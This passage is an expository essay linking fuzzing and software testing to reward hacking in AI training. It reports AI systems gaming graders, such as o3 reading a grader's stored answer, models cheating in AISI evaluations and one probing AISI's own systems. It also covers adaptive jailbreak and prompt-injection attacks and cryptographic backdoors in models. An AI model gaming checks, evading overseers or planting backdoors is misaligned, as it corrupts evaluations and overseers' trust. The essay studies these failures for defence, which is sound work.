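With differential testing, the tester doesn't have to state the rule. The tester gives the same input to two programs that should behave identically, and if the results differ, at least one program is wrong. The comparison of Claude's Python interpreter with CPython was a test of this kind. So was the grader in the 21-bug experiment, but it could use a corrected version of each program only because somebody had already found the bug.

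The second program can be much simpler than the one under test. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) recommends writing a slow, straightforward version of an algorithm and checking the fast one against it. His example is a bug in `regex`, Rust's library for searching text with patterns. The pattern `.abb|b` matches either any character followed by "abb" or a single "b". Searching "zabb" should return the whole text, because that match starts first. An older version returned only "b".

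Another programmer had explained that a general-purpose fuzzer missed this bug because it had no oracle for correct matches. Returning "b" is normal behavior for the library, so only a comparison with the right answer reveals the error. matklad wrote a small fuzzer with such an oracle. It found a different bug in the same version and then the one he wanted. He admits that this is a weak argument for fuzzing because he knew which bug he was looking for, though he wasn't looking for the other one.

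Programs can also differ for legitimate reasons. The C standard leaves the effect of some operations undefined, such as the signed overflow in mruby, and two correct compilers may treat them differently. Regehr and Livinskii explain in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* that YARPGen, a generator of random C and C++ programs, therefore produces only programs free of undefined behavior. This saves testers from having to sort real compiler bugs from harmless disagreements, and YARPGen has found a large number of compiler bugs. Differential testing still misses any mistake that both programs share. Shared mistakes are more likely if one developer copied the other's code or both developers misread the standard in the same way.

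### Stating a property

In property-based testing, the developer states something that should be true of the output for every valid input, and a tool generates inputs to look for a counterexample. An ordinary test of a sorting function might check that 2, 10, 5, 4 comes out as 2, 4, 5, 10. A property-based test checks that no number in the output is larger than the one after it, whatever the input was.

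Developers can easily choose a property that is too weak. A function that always returns an empty list passes this sorting test, because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order. The test also has to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had Claude write the properties. Their agent reads a function's name, documentation and comments, infers what should be true, and writes tests for Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. If a test fails, the agent considers whether the program or the test is wrong before reporting a bug.

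One success was in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. Its function `numpy.random.wald` draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. Claude wrote a test for this property, and the test failed. The function subtracted two nearly equal numbers, which can lose most of the accurate digits and produce a negative result. Claude's proposed fix was wrong, but the researchers traced the cause and wrote a better formula that reduced the relative error by almost ten orders of magnitude. NumPy's maintainers accepted it.

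A negative random number wouldn't crash NumPy, but knowing that the distribution has no negative values was enough to recognize the bug, without a second implementation for comparison. Other useful properties are just as simple. In a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service, the agent tested whether splitting a dictionary into pieces and rejoining them gave back the original, and found that the splitting function kept returning the first piece.

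The weak point is the agent's guess about the rule. Unlike a crash, a failed property needs review to show that something went wrong, because the property itself may be mistaken. The agent produced 984 reports on more than 100 Python packages. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged 56 per cent to be real bugs, and 32 per cent to be both real and worth reporting. They then ranked all the reports with Claude's help, and 86 per cent of the top-scoring ones were real.

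Even reports that the researchers had picked by hand could be wrong. They sent five to maintainers, including one about python-dateutil, a date library. The agent had tested whether the library's Easter function always returns a Sunday, and for some years in the Julian calendar it returned a date that Python placed on another day. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the Julian and Gregorian calendars assign weekdays to dates differently.

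## Evolution and reinforcement learning against flawed graders

GenProg repairs faulty programs. It makes random changes to the code, runs each version on a set of tests, and makes more variants of the versions that pass the most tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a sorting program that sometimes failed. GenProg changed it to return an empty list every time. This version passed every test because the tests, like the weak sorting test in the previous section, checked only whether the output was in order.

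GenProg works much like a fuzzer, but it tries to satisfy a test instead of breaking a program. The test acts as a grader, which scores candidates, and a candidate that exploits a flaw in the grader can look like a success. The same can happen in reinforcement learning, where developers train an AI model by scoring its behavior and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way the grader's designers did not intend.

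### Early cases from digital evolution

In another GenProg experiment, the grader compared each program's output with the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One program had deleted the files, and because the grader then had nothing to compare, it gave every program full marks.

In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They braked so violently that the force was too large for the simulator to store, and the number rolled over to zero, much as V8 recorded 66,000 inputs as 464. The simulator therefore reported no strain on the aircraft or the pilot. This led Feldt to propose using evolution to test software, and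 his work later helped to establish the field of search-based software engineering.

A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert. The player found a series of moves that completed the first level without starting the next one. The platforms blinked, and the player collected points for as long as the game ran. This raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The developers of another version of the game had not known about the bug.

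Lehman and colleagues chose 32 such stories from 90 that researchers had sent them, so the collection can't show how often evolution exploits a flaw. But in these three cases the algorithm found the flaw without any information that one existed and without any model of a sorted list or an aircraft.

### The parts of the loop

Reinforcement learning on a language model works in a similar way. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a grader scores each one. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each answer's score with the group's average. If 15 of 16 answers score 0 and one scores 1, the average is 1/16, and training strongly favors the answer that scored 1. If all 16 score 0, the model learns nothing from that question.

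| Part | AFL | GenProg | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | An input file | A version of the program | An answer from the model |
| Variation | Random changes to saved files | Random changes to code | Chance in how the model picks each word |
| Signal that guides the search | New edges and hit counts | Number of tests passed | The grader's score |
| Oracle that judges the result | A crash or sanitizer report | The same tests | The same grader |

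AFL uses a signal to guide its search and a separate oracle to detect bugs, so a weak oracle only makes it miss bugs, as with the invoice function. In GenProg and reinforcement learning, the same grader guides the search and judges the results, so a flaw in it steers the search towards wrong answers and also hides the mistake until a person or a stricter grader detects it.

A fuzzer finds flaws so that developers can fix the program, but when training finds a flaw in the grader, it teaches the model to exploit that flaw. The habit may remain when people use the model for something else.

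### Searching for novelty and searching for a score

AFL saves an input if it reaches new code, while training reinforces an answer only if it scores better than the alternatives. Suppose an answer can exploit a grader only by doing two unusual things at once. If a program bug had the same requirement, AFL might save an input that did one of them, provided it reached new code, and find the other later. An answer that does only one earns no extra score, so training doesn't make it more common. The model has to do both in the same answer by chance, just as a fuzzer does with a check it must pass all at once.

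Evolutionary algorithms can also search for novelty. Kenneth Stanley was breeding pictures on a website called Picbreeder when he noticed that an alien face's eyes had started to look like car wheels. He soon had a picture of a car, which he had not set out to make. This gave him the idea for novelty search, which he developed with Joel Lehman. At each step, it keeps the results that differ most from earlier ones. Novelty search is closer to AFL than GenProg is, because GenProg keeps whatever passes the most tests.

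When the flaw is in the grader, a search for a high score has one advantage over AFL, which is not particularly designed to repeat a crash it has already caused. Training makes a successful exploit more likely the next time, so an exploit can quickly become common once the model finds it. If a model exploits a flaw in one answer out of 1,000, and each training step scores 256 answers, the exploit appears about once every four steps. At one answer in a billion, the first exploit would take about four million steps.

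### Planting flaws in a judge

Researchers evaluate fuzzers by planting bugs in programs. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) similarly planted flaws in a grader. Developers often use a language model to grade tasks that have no single correct answer, such as giving health advice. These graders have biases, for example towards long or flattering answers, and it is hard to tell whether a rising score comes from a bias or from better answers.

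The researchers therefore added a bias of their own. One judge scored each answer normally, and a second checked for a particular feature, which earned the answer a bonus of 0.5. Training used only the total, but the researchers recorded both parts. They tested four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a fixed format. They paired each feature with two sets of tasks, one for following instructions and one for healthcare, and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, separately in each of the eight settings.

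The model exploited the bias in six of them. Typically, the total score kept rising while the normal judge's score stalled or fell. Self-praise did the most damage in healthcare, where the model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

The exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. To find out why, the researchers compared how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. They used an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers and below 1 if it is more common in bad ones. On the instruction tasks, exploitation began later when the ratio was lower: at step 116 for particular words (1.09), step 301 for the format (0.86) and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). The three healthcare runs followed the same order, starting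 at step 68 (1.02), step 91 (0.91) and step 460 (0.57).

A likely explanation is that training on the task makes features of good answers more common, so the model receives the bonus more often. When a feature appears mostly in bad answers, the bonus has to outweigh the low scores those answers otherwise receive. The pattern comes from only six runs, but it resembles AFL's progress towards a JPEG.

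The model never exploited two of the biases, blessings in the instruction tasks and the fixed format in healthcare. The researchers suspect that it rarely or never produced those features, so it didn't discover the bonus. If so, the bonus was like code behind a magic value, though the model might have found it with more training.

Planted biases have some of the same weaknesses as planted bugs. The bonus was large, and a single visible feature was enough to earn it, so the experiment is little help in predicting how quickly training would find a subtle bias. The normal judge was also a language model and must have had biases of its own. But researchers could see when the search found each flaw, which they can't do in ordinary training.

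### One loophole or twenty-six

The flaw can also be in the code that runs the tests. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) describes a set of programming problems in which Qwen3-4B could overwrite the function that checked its solution. The model was not told it could do this, though the problem mentioned the function's name. In an early version of the experiment, the untrained model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09 per cent of its answers. In every training run, the model discovered it within about 80 to 100 steps. Afterwards the model exploited it 79 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had varied the function's name. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never tried to exploit it.

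Other researchers found it much harder to produce reward hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole, each with its own flawed grader. The problems included hints. The researchers trained larger models from the same Qwen3 family, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many training variations. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless told to look for exploits. Some of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts with bugs that the tests had missed.

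The number of loopholes may explain part of the difference. When every problem has the same flaw, each success reinforces the same trick, but with 26 flaws the model has to discover each trick separately or learn a general habit of looking for them. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models don't readily form that habit. After being fine-tuned on examples of some exploits, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, used other kinds of exploit without being told to in about 25 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 5 per cent for Qwen3 32B. Whether training finds a flaw therefore depends on the model as well as the grader, just as different fuzzers find different bugs in the same program.

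### What trained models do on new tasks

If training creates a general habit, it should show up on tasks outside the training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this in eight settings. In one, a model had to complete several small tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The checking program looked only at the format of the answers, so the model could either report the problem or invent an answer. In another, the model handled customer complaints and had to give each customer a link for rating its service. The researchers counted it as gaming if the model left out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones.

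They compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four exploited their tasks more often afterwards, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent in the others, possibly because the training included so much programming.

Some of this increase reflects greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a task to cheat. The comparison can't show whether the graders rewarded cheating in training or the models learned to reason in a way that leads to it. Outsiders can't check because developers seldom publish their training tasks.

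Exploitable rewards may also lead models to misbehave in ways other than cheating, such as sabotaging code. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite 2025 research by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as some of the evidence for this.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives examples from a more capable model. METR, which tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. The grader compared the program's result with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3 wrote code that searched the grader's memory for that answer, returned it, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. The program appeared correct and almost infinitely fast.

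o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, METR's large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, but the tasks were also harder and METR ran the model differently. METR's methods had missed some cases of cheating by another model, so these rates may be too low.

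Newer models still do this. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined its tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to find a hidden string inside a simulated network without breaking the rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat in some of the runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a machine outside the task. In one case, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

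### A searcher that can read the grader

A language model can understand a good deal about its task, whereas GenProg, fuzzers and the training algorithm that adjusts the model's weights have no awareness that they are cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the speed task was what the user wanted, and o3 answered no every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its cheating was acceptable. Telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it.

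This understanding may develop only gradually. EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits and searched the model's written reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". Early on, when the model exploited 0.45 per cent of its tasks, the reasoning for 35 of the 56 exploits contained no such words. In those cases the model had apparently been trying to solve the problem and had written the exploit by accident. Later, when the rate was 6.6 per cent, only 32 of 192 exploits lacked such words in their reasoning. EleutherAI used supervised training, in which a model imitates examples, so the same change may not occur in reinforcement learning. Searching for words is also a crude test of intent, and the AI Security Institute found that recent models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

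Still, a model that can reason about its grader doesn't have to find flaws by chance. For example, a grader might give full marks to any answer containing Zalewski's password, `h4ck3d by p1gZ`. A model that has never seen the password would almost certainly never write it by chance, so training alone wouldn't find the flaw, but a model that can read the grader's code can copy the password on its first attempt. If that attempt earns a reward, training makes the model more likely to read the grader and look for such flaws.

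Evolution did not give GenProg's programs any ability to think about their tests, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model starts with a model that already has some of that ability and often improves it. The difference is roughly that between a fuzzer and a person who reads the code, except that a blind process can produce a model that reads the code.

### Is an optimizer an attacker?

Researchers disagree about whether developers should think of this pressure as an attacker. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that they should. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), his fictional dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he considers a program that receives one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10<sup>2,400</sup> possible inputs. Even if 10<sup>100</sup> of them make the program misbehave, trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the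 end of the universe, while someone who understands the program may find one quickly.

Yudkowsky says the danger comes more from optimization than from an enemy. Anything that systematically selects for unusual states can push a system into states its designers never imagined. He therefore recommends designs that rely on as few assumptions as possible, instead of trying to guess and block each attack. A later dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, raises the case of new kinds of system that face this pressure, where developers can't look up established practices.

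*Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) uses a normal distribution to show that picking the best of many options makes rare outcomes common. If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, a single random draw has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of exceeding 4, but the largest of a million draws almost certainly exceeds it.

A second example shows how a small error in the goal can reverse the result. Suppose we want the number between 0 and 1 that is furthest from 0.501. The answer is 0, but if we write 0.499 by mistake, the answer is 1. With only ten random numbers to choose from, we would usually pick the same one for either goal, so the mistake matters much more when every number is available. Garrabrant stresses that this happens with any strong optimization, even when nobody is trying to cause harm.

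Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects that training contains no intelligence looking for flaws. If a security measure stops 99 per cent of new attacks, attackers study it and switch to the 1 per cent that work, so it soon stops almost none. But if a training method gives a model good values 99 per cent of the time, the training algorithm won't study the method and adapt to defeat it. In Pope's view, real adversaries appear when users try to trick a finished model, or when training has already produced a hostile one. He thinks developers should aim to avoid producing a hostile model and don't need a method that could withstand one.

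One reply is that training is neutral but is still a search for whatever scores well, so developers have to ask what it might find. On this view, the choice of data and scoring can determine whether the resulting model is an adversary.

The evidence from fuzzing supports Yudkowsky on one point: the absence of an adversary doesn't make a flawed grader safe. AFL finds bugs in great numbers, and GenProg and the Q\*bert player exploited their graders, all without malicious intent.

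But these searches are much weaker than an attacker in some respects. Years of fuzzing never produced the libwebp image that an attacker used. Yudkowsky's example compares random inputs with an intelligent attacker, and a fuzzer falls between the two, depending on how much feedback it gets. Garrabrant's argument has a similar limit. The largest of a million draws exceeds 4 almost every time, but it exceeds 6 only about once in a thousand times. Optimization can amplify only what the search has a realistic chance of producing, which may be why two of the eight planted biases went unexploited.

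Pope's figure of 99 per cent is safe only if the failures don't score better than the successes. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers exploit a flaw and score twice as much as the honest ones, and each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their scores. The ratio of exploits to honest answers starts at 1 to 99 and doubles each round. Exploits are in the majority after seven rounds, at 128 to 99, and make up 91 per cent of answers after ten. If exploits score the same as honest answers, they stay at 1 per cent however long training lasts. Real training is less regular, but the increase from 0.09 to 79 per cent in the programming experiment is the same effect.

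Pope could reply that the developers in this example made an ordinary mistake in rewarding the wrong thing and need only correct it. That sometimes works. GenProg's developers eventually fixed their graders and got useful repairs. In another case that Lehman and colleagues describe, physicists working with William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected their model to rule this out, but the algorithm found another arrangement that broke a different law of physics, and they gave up. Running the same search on the corrected model had much the same effect as an attacker trying again, even though the algorithm did not analyze the correction.

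Pope's exception for models that are already hostile matters more as models learn to reason about their graders. A model that reads the scoring program and looks for a way around it acts much like an attacker during that task, whatever its wider aims. The AI Security Institute found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that the details of their training have a large influence. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight settings and found that xAI's Grok 4 exploited its tasks most often, and two Claude models from the same year least often.

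## Defences that only hide the signal from the search

When an automated attack on a safeguard runs for a long time without success, the search may have lost the feedback it depends on, though developers often take such a result as a sign that the safeguard works. In 2019 two research teams caused this loss of feedback on purpose, to stop attackers from fuzzing commercial software.

### Programs built to resist fuzzing

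Both teams had in mind companies that sell programs without the source code. Such a company can fuzz an ordinary build itself and release a protected one, so that attackers find the remaining bugs more slowly than it does. Güler, Aschermann and colleagues (2019), in *AntiFuzz*, examined 19 bug-finding tools and found that each relies on at least one of four assumptions. Their tool adds code that breaks all four:

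| What the search relies on | What the protected program does |
|---|---|
| It can make many runs per second | Pauses when it rejects a malformed input |
| New coverage means new behavior | Runs irrelevant code that changes with every input |
| A crash is visible from outside | Intercepts the crash and exits normally |
| A solver can work out what a comparison requires | Compares cryptographic hashes of the two values |

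In the experiments, the program paused for three quarters of a second on malformed input. This hardly affects someone who occasionally opens a damaged file, but most of a fuzzer's inputs are malformed, so a fuzzer that normally makes 1,000 runs a second would manage one or two. The irrelevant code disrupts the coverage signal because the program uses a hash of the whole input to choose which parts of that code to run. Changing a single bit therefore makes different code run, so nearly every input looks new, and AFL fills its queue with files that bring it no closer to a bug.

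Eight tools needed at most a few minutes to crash an unprotected test program that fails on one four-letter input. None crashed the fully protected version in 100 hours. In protected versions of the LAVA-M programs, which contain planted bugs, the fuzzers found nothing in 24 hours, although one had found 1,926 crashes in the unprotected version of `who`. On eight real programs, the protection typically reduced coverage by 90 to 95 per cent.

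*FuzziFication* (Jung, Hu and colleagues, 2019) lets the developer limit how much the protection slows normal use. It adds misleading branches and puts delays in code that ordinary files rarely reach, such as error handling. It slowed eight real programs by 3.7 per cent on average. Over three days, fuzzers found 93 per cent fewer crashes in the four programs where the team counted them. That figure probably overstates the drop in bugs found, because the researchers counted crashes on different paths separately, and one bug can cause several. In LAVA-M, where each bug is numbered, the fuzzers found 67.5 per cent fewer bugs. The protection did little for the image library libjpeg, because the limit on slowdown allowed only nine blocks of extra code.

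Neither tool removes any bugs, so an attacker who learns of a flaw in some other way can still exploit it. Güler and colleagues acknowledge that a person can probably strip out AntiFuzz's protection fairly easily. *A Survey of Network Protocol Fuzzing* (2024) describes a fuzzer that counters such defences by prioritising code that performs sensitive memory operations.

These defences don't hinder a company that fuzzes its own unprotected build. But a customer who fuzzed the protected build to judge its quality would get a reassuring result even if the build contained many bugs.

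### Gradients that lead nowhere

Machine learning researchers had already created this problem, often unintentionally. In the years before 2018, they published many defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The standard way to find one uses the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's score. The attacker repeatedly changes every pixel slightly in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely. The gradient provides much more information than the feedback a fuzzer gets, but a defence can make it just as useless.

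Suppose a defence rounds the brightness of every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. But the classifier may be as easy to fool as before. Since the rounded image looks almost the same as the original, the attacker can calculate a gradient as if the rounding weren't there, and that approximation is often good enough.

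*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed they would hold up against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, wrong, random or numerically unusable. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Under attack, the six classified at most 9 per cent of images correctly, and the seventh classified 55 per cent correctly.

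The other two defenses trained the classifier on adversarial examples. The better one still classified 47 per cent of images correctly, which is poor by security standards but a real improvement.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defense has only broken the gradient. One is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. The gradient attack has more information and should do better, so if it does worse, the gradients are probably misleading. Other researchers began to treat the list as a complete test, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that a defense can pass it and still appear strong only because its gradients are useless.

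Some of these defenses broke the gradient by accident, which can happen when researchers test several designs against one fixed attack and keep whichever resists it best. This process is itself a search, and it scores each design only by how well it resists that attack. A design that disables the attack therefore scores as well as one that makes the classifier robust, much as in reward hacking.

### Later defenses

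Researchers responded by testing their defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense. By 2020, nearly all new defenses had such tests. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 of these defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and got around all of them, mostly with simpler attacks than the defenders had tried. The defenders' usual mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without rethinking it for the new one. One defense deliberately made the network's output jump so much that its gradients were useless.

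Adaptive attacks can be partly automated, although Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that they could not be. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a tool that searches through combinations of known attack techniques, which people still had to supply. On 24 defenses, the tool generally matched or beat the best standard tool, and on ten of them it found between 3 and 51 per cent more adversarial examples.

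Defences for language models have failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which text from a third party hijacks the model. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that reword the prompt, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

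That search was a genetic algorithm, a relative of fuzzing, in which a language model suggested the changes. Gradients, which are effective on images, were unreliable on text because a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 people, who succeeded in every scenario they were given.

Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit the computation their attacks could use, because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all. A defense that can be broken with a day of heavy computation may still deter casual attackers, as anti-fuzzing does. But readers could not tell from the near-zero attack success rates originally reported whether a defense was unbreakable or just took that much computation to break.

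### A trigger that testing doesn't reach

All of these defenses left flaws that a better search could find. A planted trigger, the neural network's version of a magic value, can be much harder to reach. The network behaves normally until an input meets a secret condition, and then does what the person who planted the trigger wants.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on a sample of past applications. But the company has built in a backdoor, and it sells customers advice on which few digits of an application to change so that the model always approves it.

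A simple version of their construction shows why sampling fails. Suppose the network divides the numbers in its input into 64 groups and checks whether each group has an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. The backdoor opens if all 64 results match a secret pattern. An input chosen without knowledge of the pattern has a 1 in 2<sup>64</sup> chance of matching, the same chance as guessing an eight-byte magic value. Someone who knows the pattern can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group.

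If the model misbehaves on a fraction *r* of ordinary applications, the chance that all *n* in the bank's random sample look normal is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/*n*. A million normal results are therefore good evidence that the model misbehaves on fewer than three ordinary applications in a million. The Good–Turing estimate would be just as reassuring. But both estimates apply only to applications drawn at random, so they don't cover those that the company's customers choose.

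Anyone inspecting this simple network could find the extra machinery and read off the pattern, so the researchers replaced the pattern with a digital signature. The network treats part of its input as a message and part as a signature, and the backdoor opens only if the signature is valid. As with the signature checks that stop REDQUEEN, the network doesn't contain the key needed to make a valid signature.

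The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on this assumption. If it holds, every training method has a counterpart that produces backdoored models, and a tester without the secret key can't feasibly find even one input on which a backdoored model differs from the honest one. Seeing inputs that have triggered the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones. An inspector who reads the weights may still notice that the network contains a signature check.

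The second theorem also covers inspectors, but only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer and a first layer of random numbers. The dishonest company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the source of randomness. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can detect the tampering, even with access to all the weights and training data. Unlike the first backdoor, this one is triggered by adding the same secret change to any input, so one example reveals the change.

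These proofs show what a malicious trainer could do, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done it. The second theorem also doesn't extend to the large networks in use today, whose first layers are trained at length after their random start. But the first shows that no amount of input-output testing can rule out a backdoor in a model from an untrusted source.

Attackers usually plant a backdoor in a language model by adding training examples that pair inputs containing the trigger with the unwanted response. This method gives them less protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the secret rule enters training only through the labels of such examples, the attacker can't hide it the way a signature hides its key. If the model learns the rule from, say, 1,000 labeled examples, a defender with that many can run the same training and obtain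 a copy of the rule. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule too hard for the defender to learn, because the model couldn't learn it either.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters matched the proof. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both did no better than chance when it was a key that made the rule as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

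However, the defender needs labeled examples of inputs that set off the trigger, and a search that has never set it off can't supply them. Kaneko's result therefore helps after an incident or a successful attack by testers, but it doesn't help determine whether an apparently clean model has a backdoor.

### Coverage for neural networks

In the simple backdoor with 64 groups, the network computes each group's result separately. A search with access to those internal values might match the groups one at a time, as AFL found the first bytes of a JPEG, and finish in a few hundred tries. A coverage signal for neural networks would therefore be useful.

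Ordinary code coverage does not help a fuzzer test a neural network, because the network mostly multiplies and adds, running nearly the same lines whatever the input. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) therefore records activations, the numbers that a network's units produce as it processes an input. The fuzzer keeps an altered input if its activations are further than a chosen distance from those of every input already kept. If that distance is too small, almost every input counts as new, which is the situation AntiFuzz creates on purpose.

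TensorFuzz's developers tested the fuzzer on a neural network that recognized handwritten digits with 98 per cent accuracy. They had deliberately written part of the network's calculation badly, so that some inputs might produce "not a number", the computer's result for an undefined calculation. No image in the standard MNIST collection of digits produced this result, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that did. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), TensorFuzz also beat random search at finding inputs on which a network and its lower-precision copy disagreed, and at provoking unwanted output from a small language model that wrote one character at a time.

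These tests had clear oracles. An undefined number is as easy to recognise as a crash, and comparing two copies of a network is differential testing. A planted trigger usually has no such oracle, because a loan approved because of the trigger looks like any other approved loan.

A simpler and more popular measure was neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding that 25 randomly chosen digit images activate nearly all the units in a digit classifier. With so few units left to activate, the measure can't guide a search much further.

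In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that increasing neuron coverage could make test sets worse. Test sets with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained inputs that were less natural and led to more biased predictions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the many faults earlier reports had credited to coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that the tests also used. Researchers have continued to debate more refined measures. In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) critically reviewed one that works layer by layer.

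A newly activated unit in a neural network doesn't have the clear meaning that a new edge often has in an ordinary program. The fuzzer can get plenty of feedback that gives no indication of where the flaws are.

### What a quiet search is worth

The value of a search that finds nothing depends on how likely it was to find a flaw if there was one. If a flaw exists with probability *p*, and the search would find it with probability *q*, then

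P(a flaw exists, given that the search found nothing) = *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

If half of 1,000 programs contain a certain kind of bug, and a fuzzer finds that bug nine times out of ten, it will find 450 of the 500 bugs. It will find nothing in the other 550 programs, 50 of which have the bug. A search that finds nothing therefore reduces the probability that a program has the bug from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent.

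Now suppose the programs are protected, and the fuzzer's success rate falls by 93 per cent, as the number of crashes did in the FuzziFication tests. The fuzzer finds about 32 bugs. That leaves 468 bugs among the 968 programs where it found nothing, or 48 per cent, so the tester has learned almost nothing from the search. For a signature-based backdoor, *q* is practically zero, and the probability that a program contains one stays the same however long the search runs.

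When the search does find a flaw, no such calculation is needed, because one working example proves that the flaw exists, even if the search was weak or its coverage signal was meaningless. The tester only has to confirm that the example works on the real system and breaks a rule that matters. Nasr and colleagues, for instance, checked their successful attacks by hand in case some had been scored as successes by mistake.

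Testers can estimate *q*, which a coverage report doesn't show, by planting flaws of the kind they fear and counting how many the search finds. They should plant the same flaws in both the protected and unprotected systems. If the search finds them only in the unprotected system, a later failure to find flaws in the protected one may be due to lost feedback. The estimate applies only to flaws similar to the planted ones, as does REDQUEEN's near-perfect score on LAVA-M.

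If *q* can't be raised, the remaining option is a defence that works without finding the flaw. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze one in which the user runs the model on several copies of an input, each slightly altered by random noise, and averages the answers. Inputs that are close together then get nearly the same answer, so a small secret change can no longer flip it. This holds for any model, including one that a malicious trainer built.

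The user has to choose how much noise to add. More noise protects against larger changes to the input but makes the answers less accurate. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that needs a larger change than the averaging covers.
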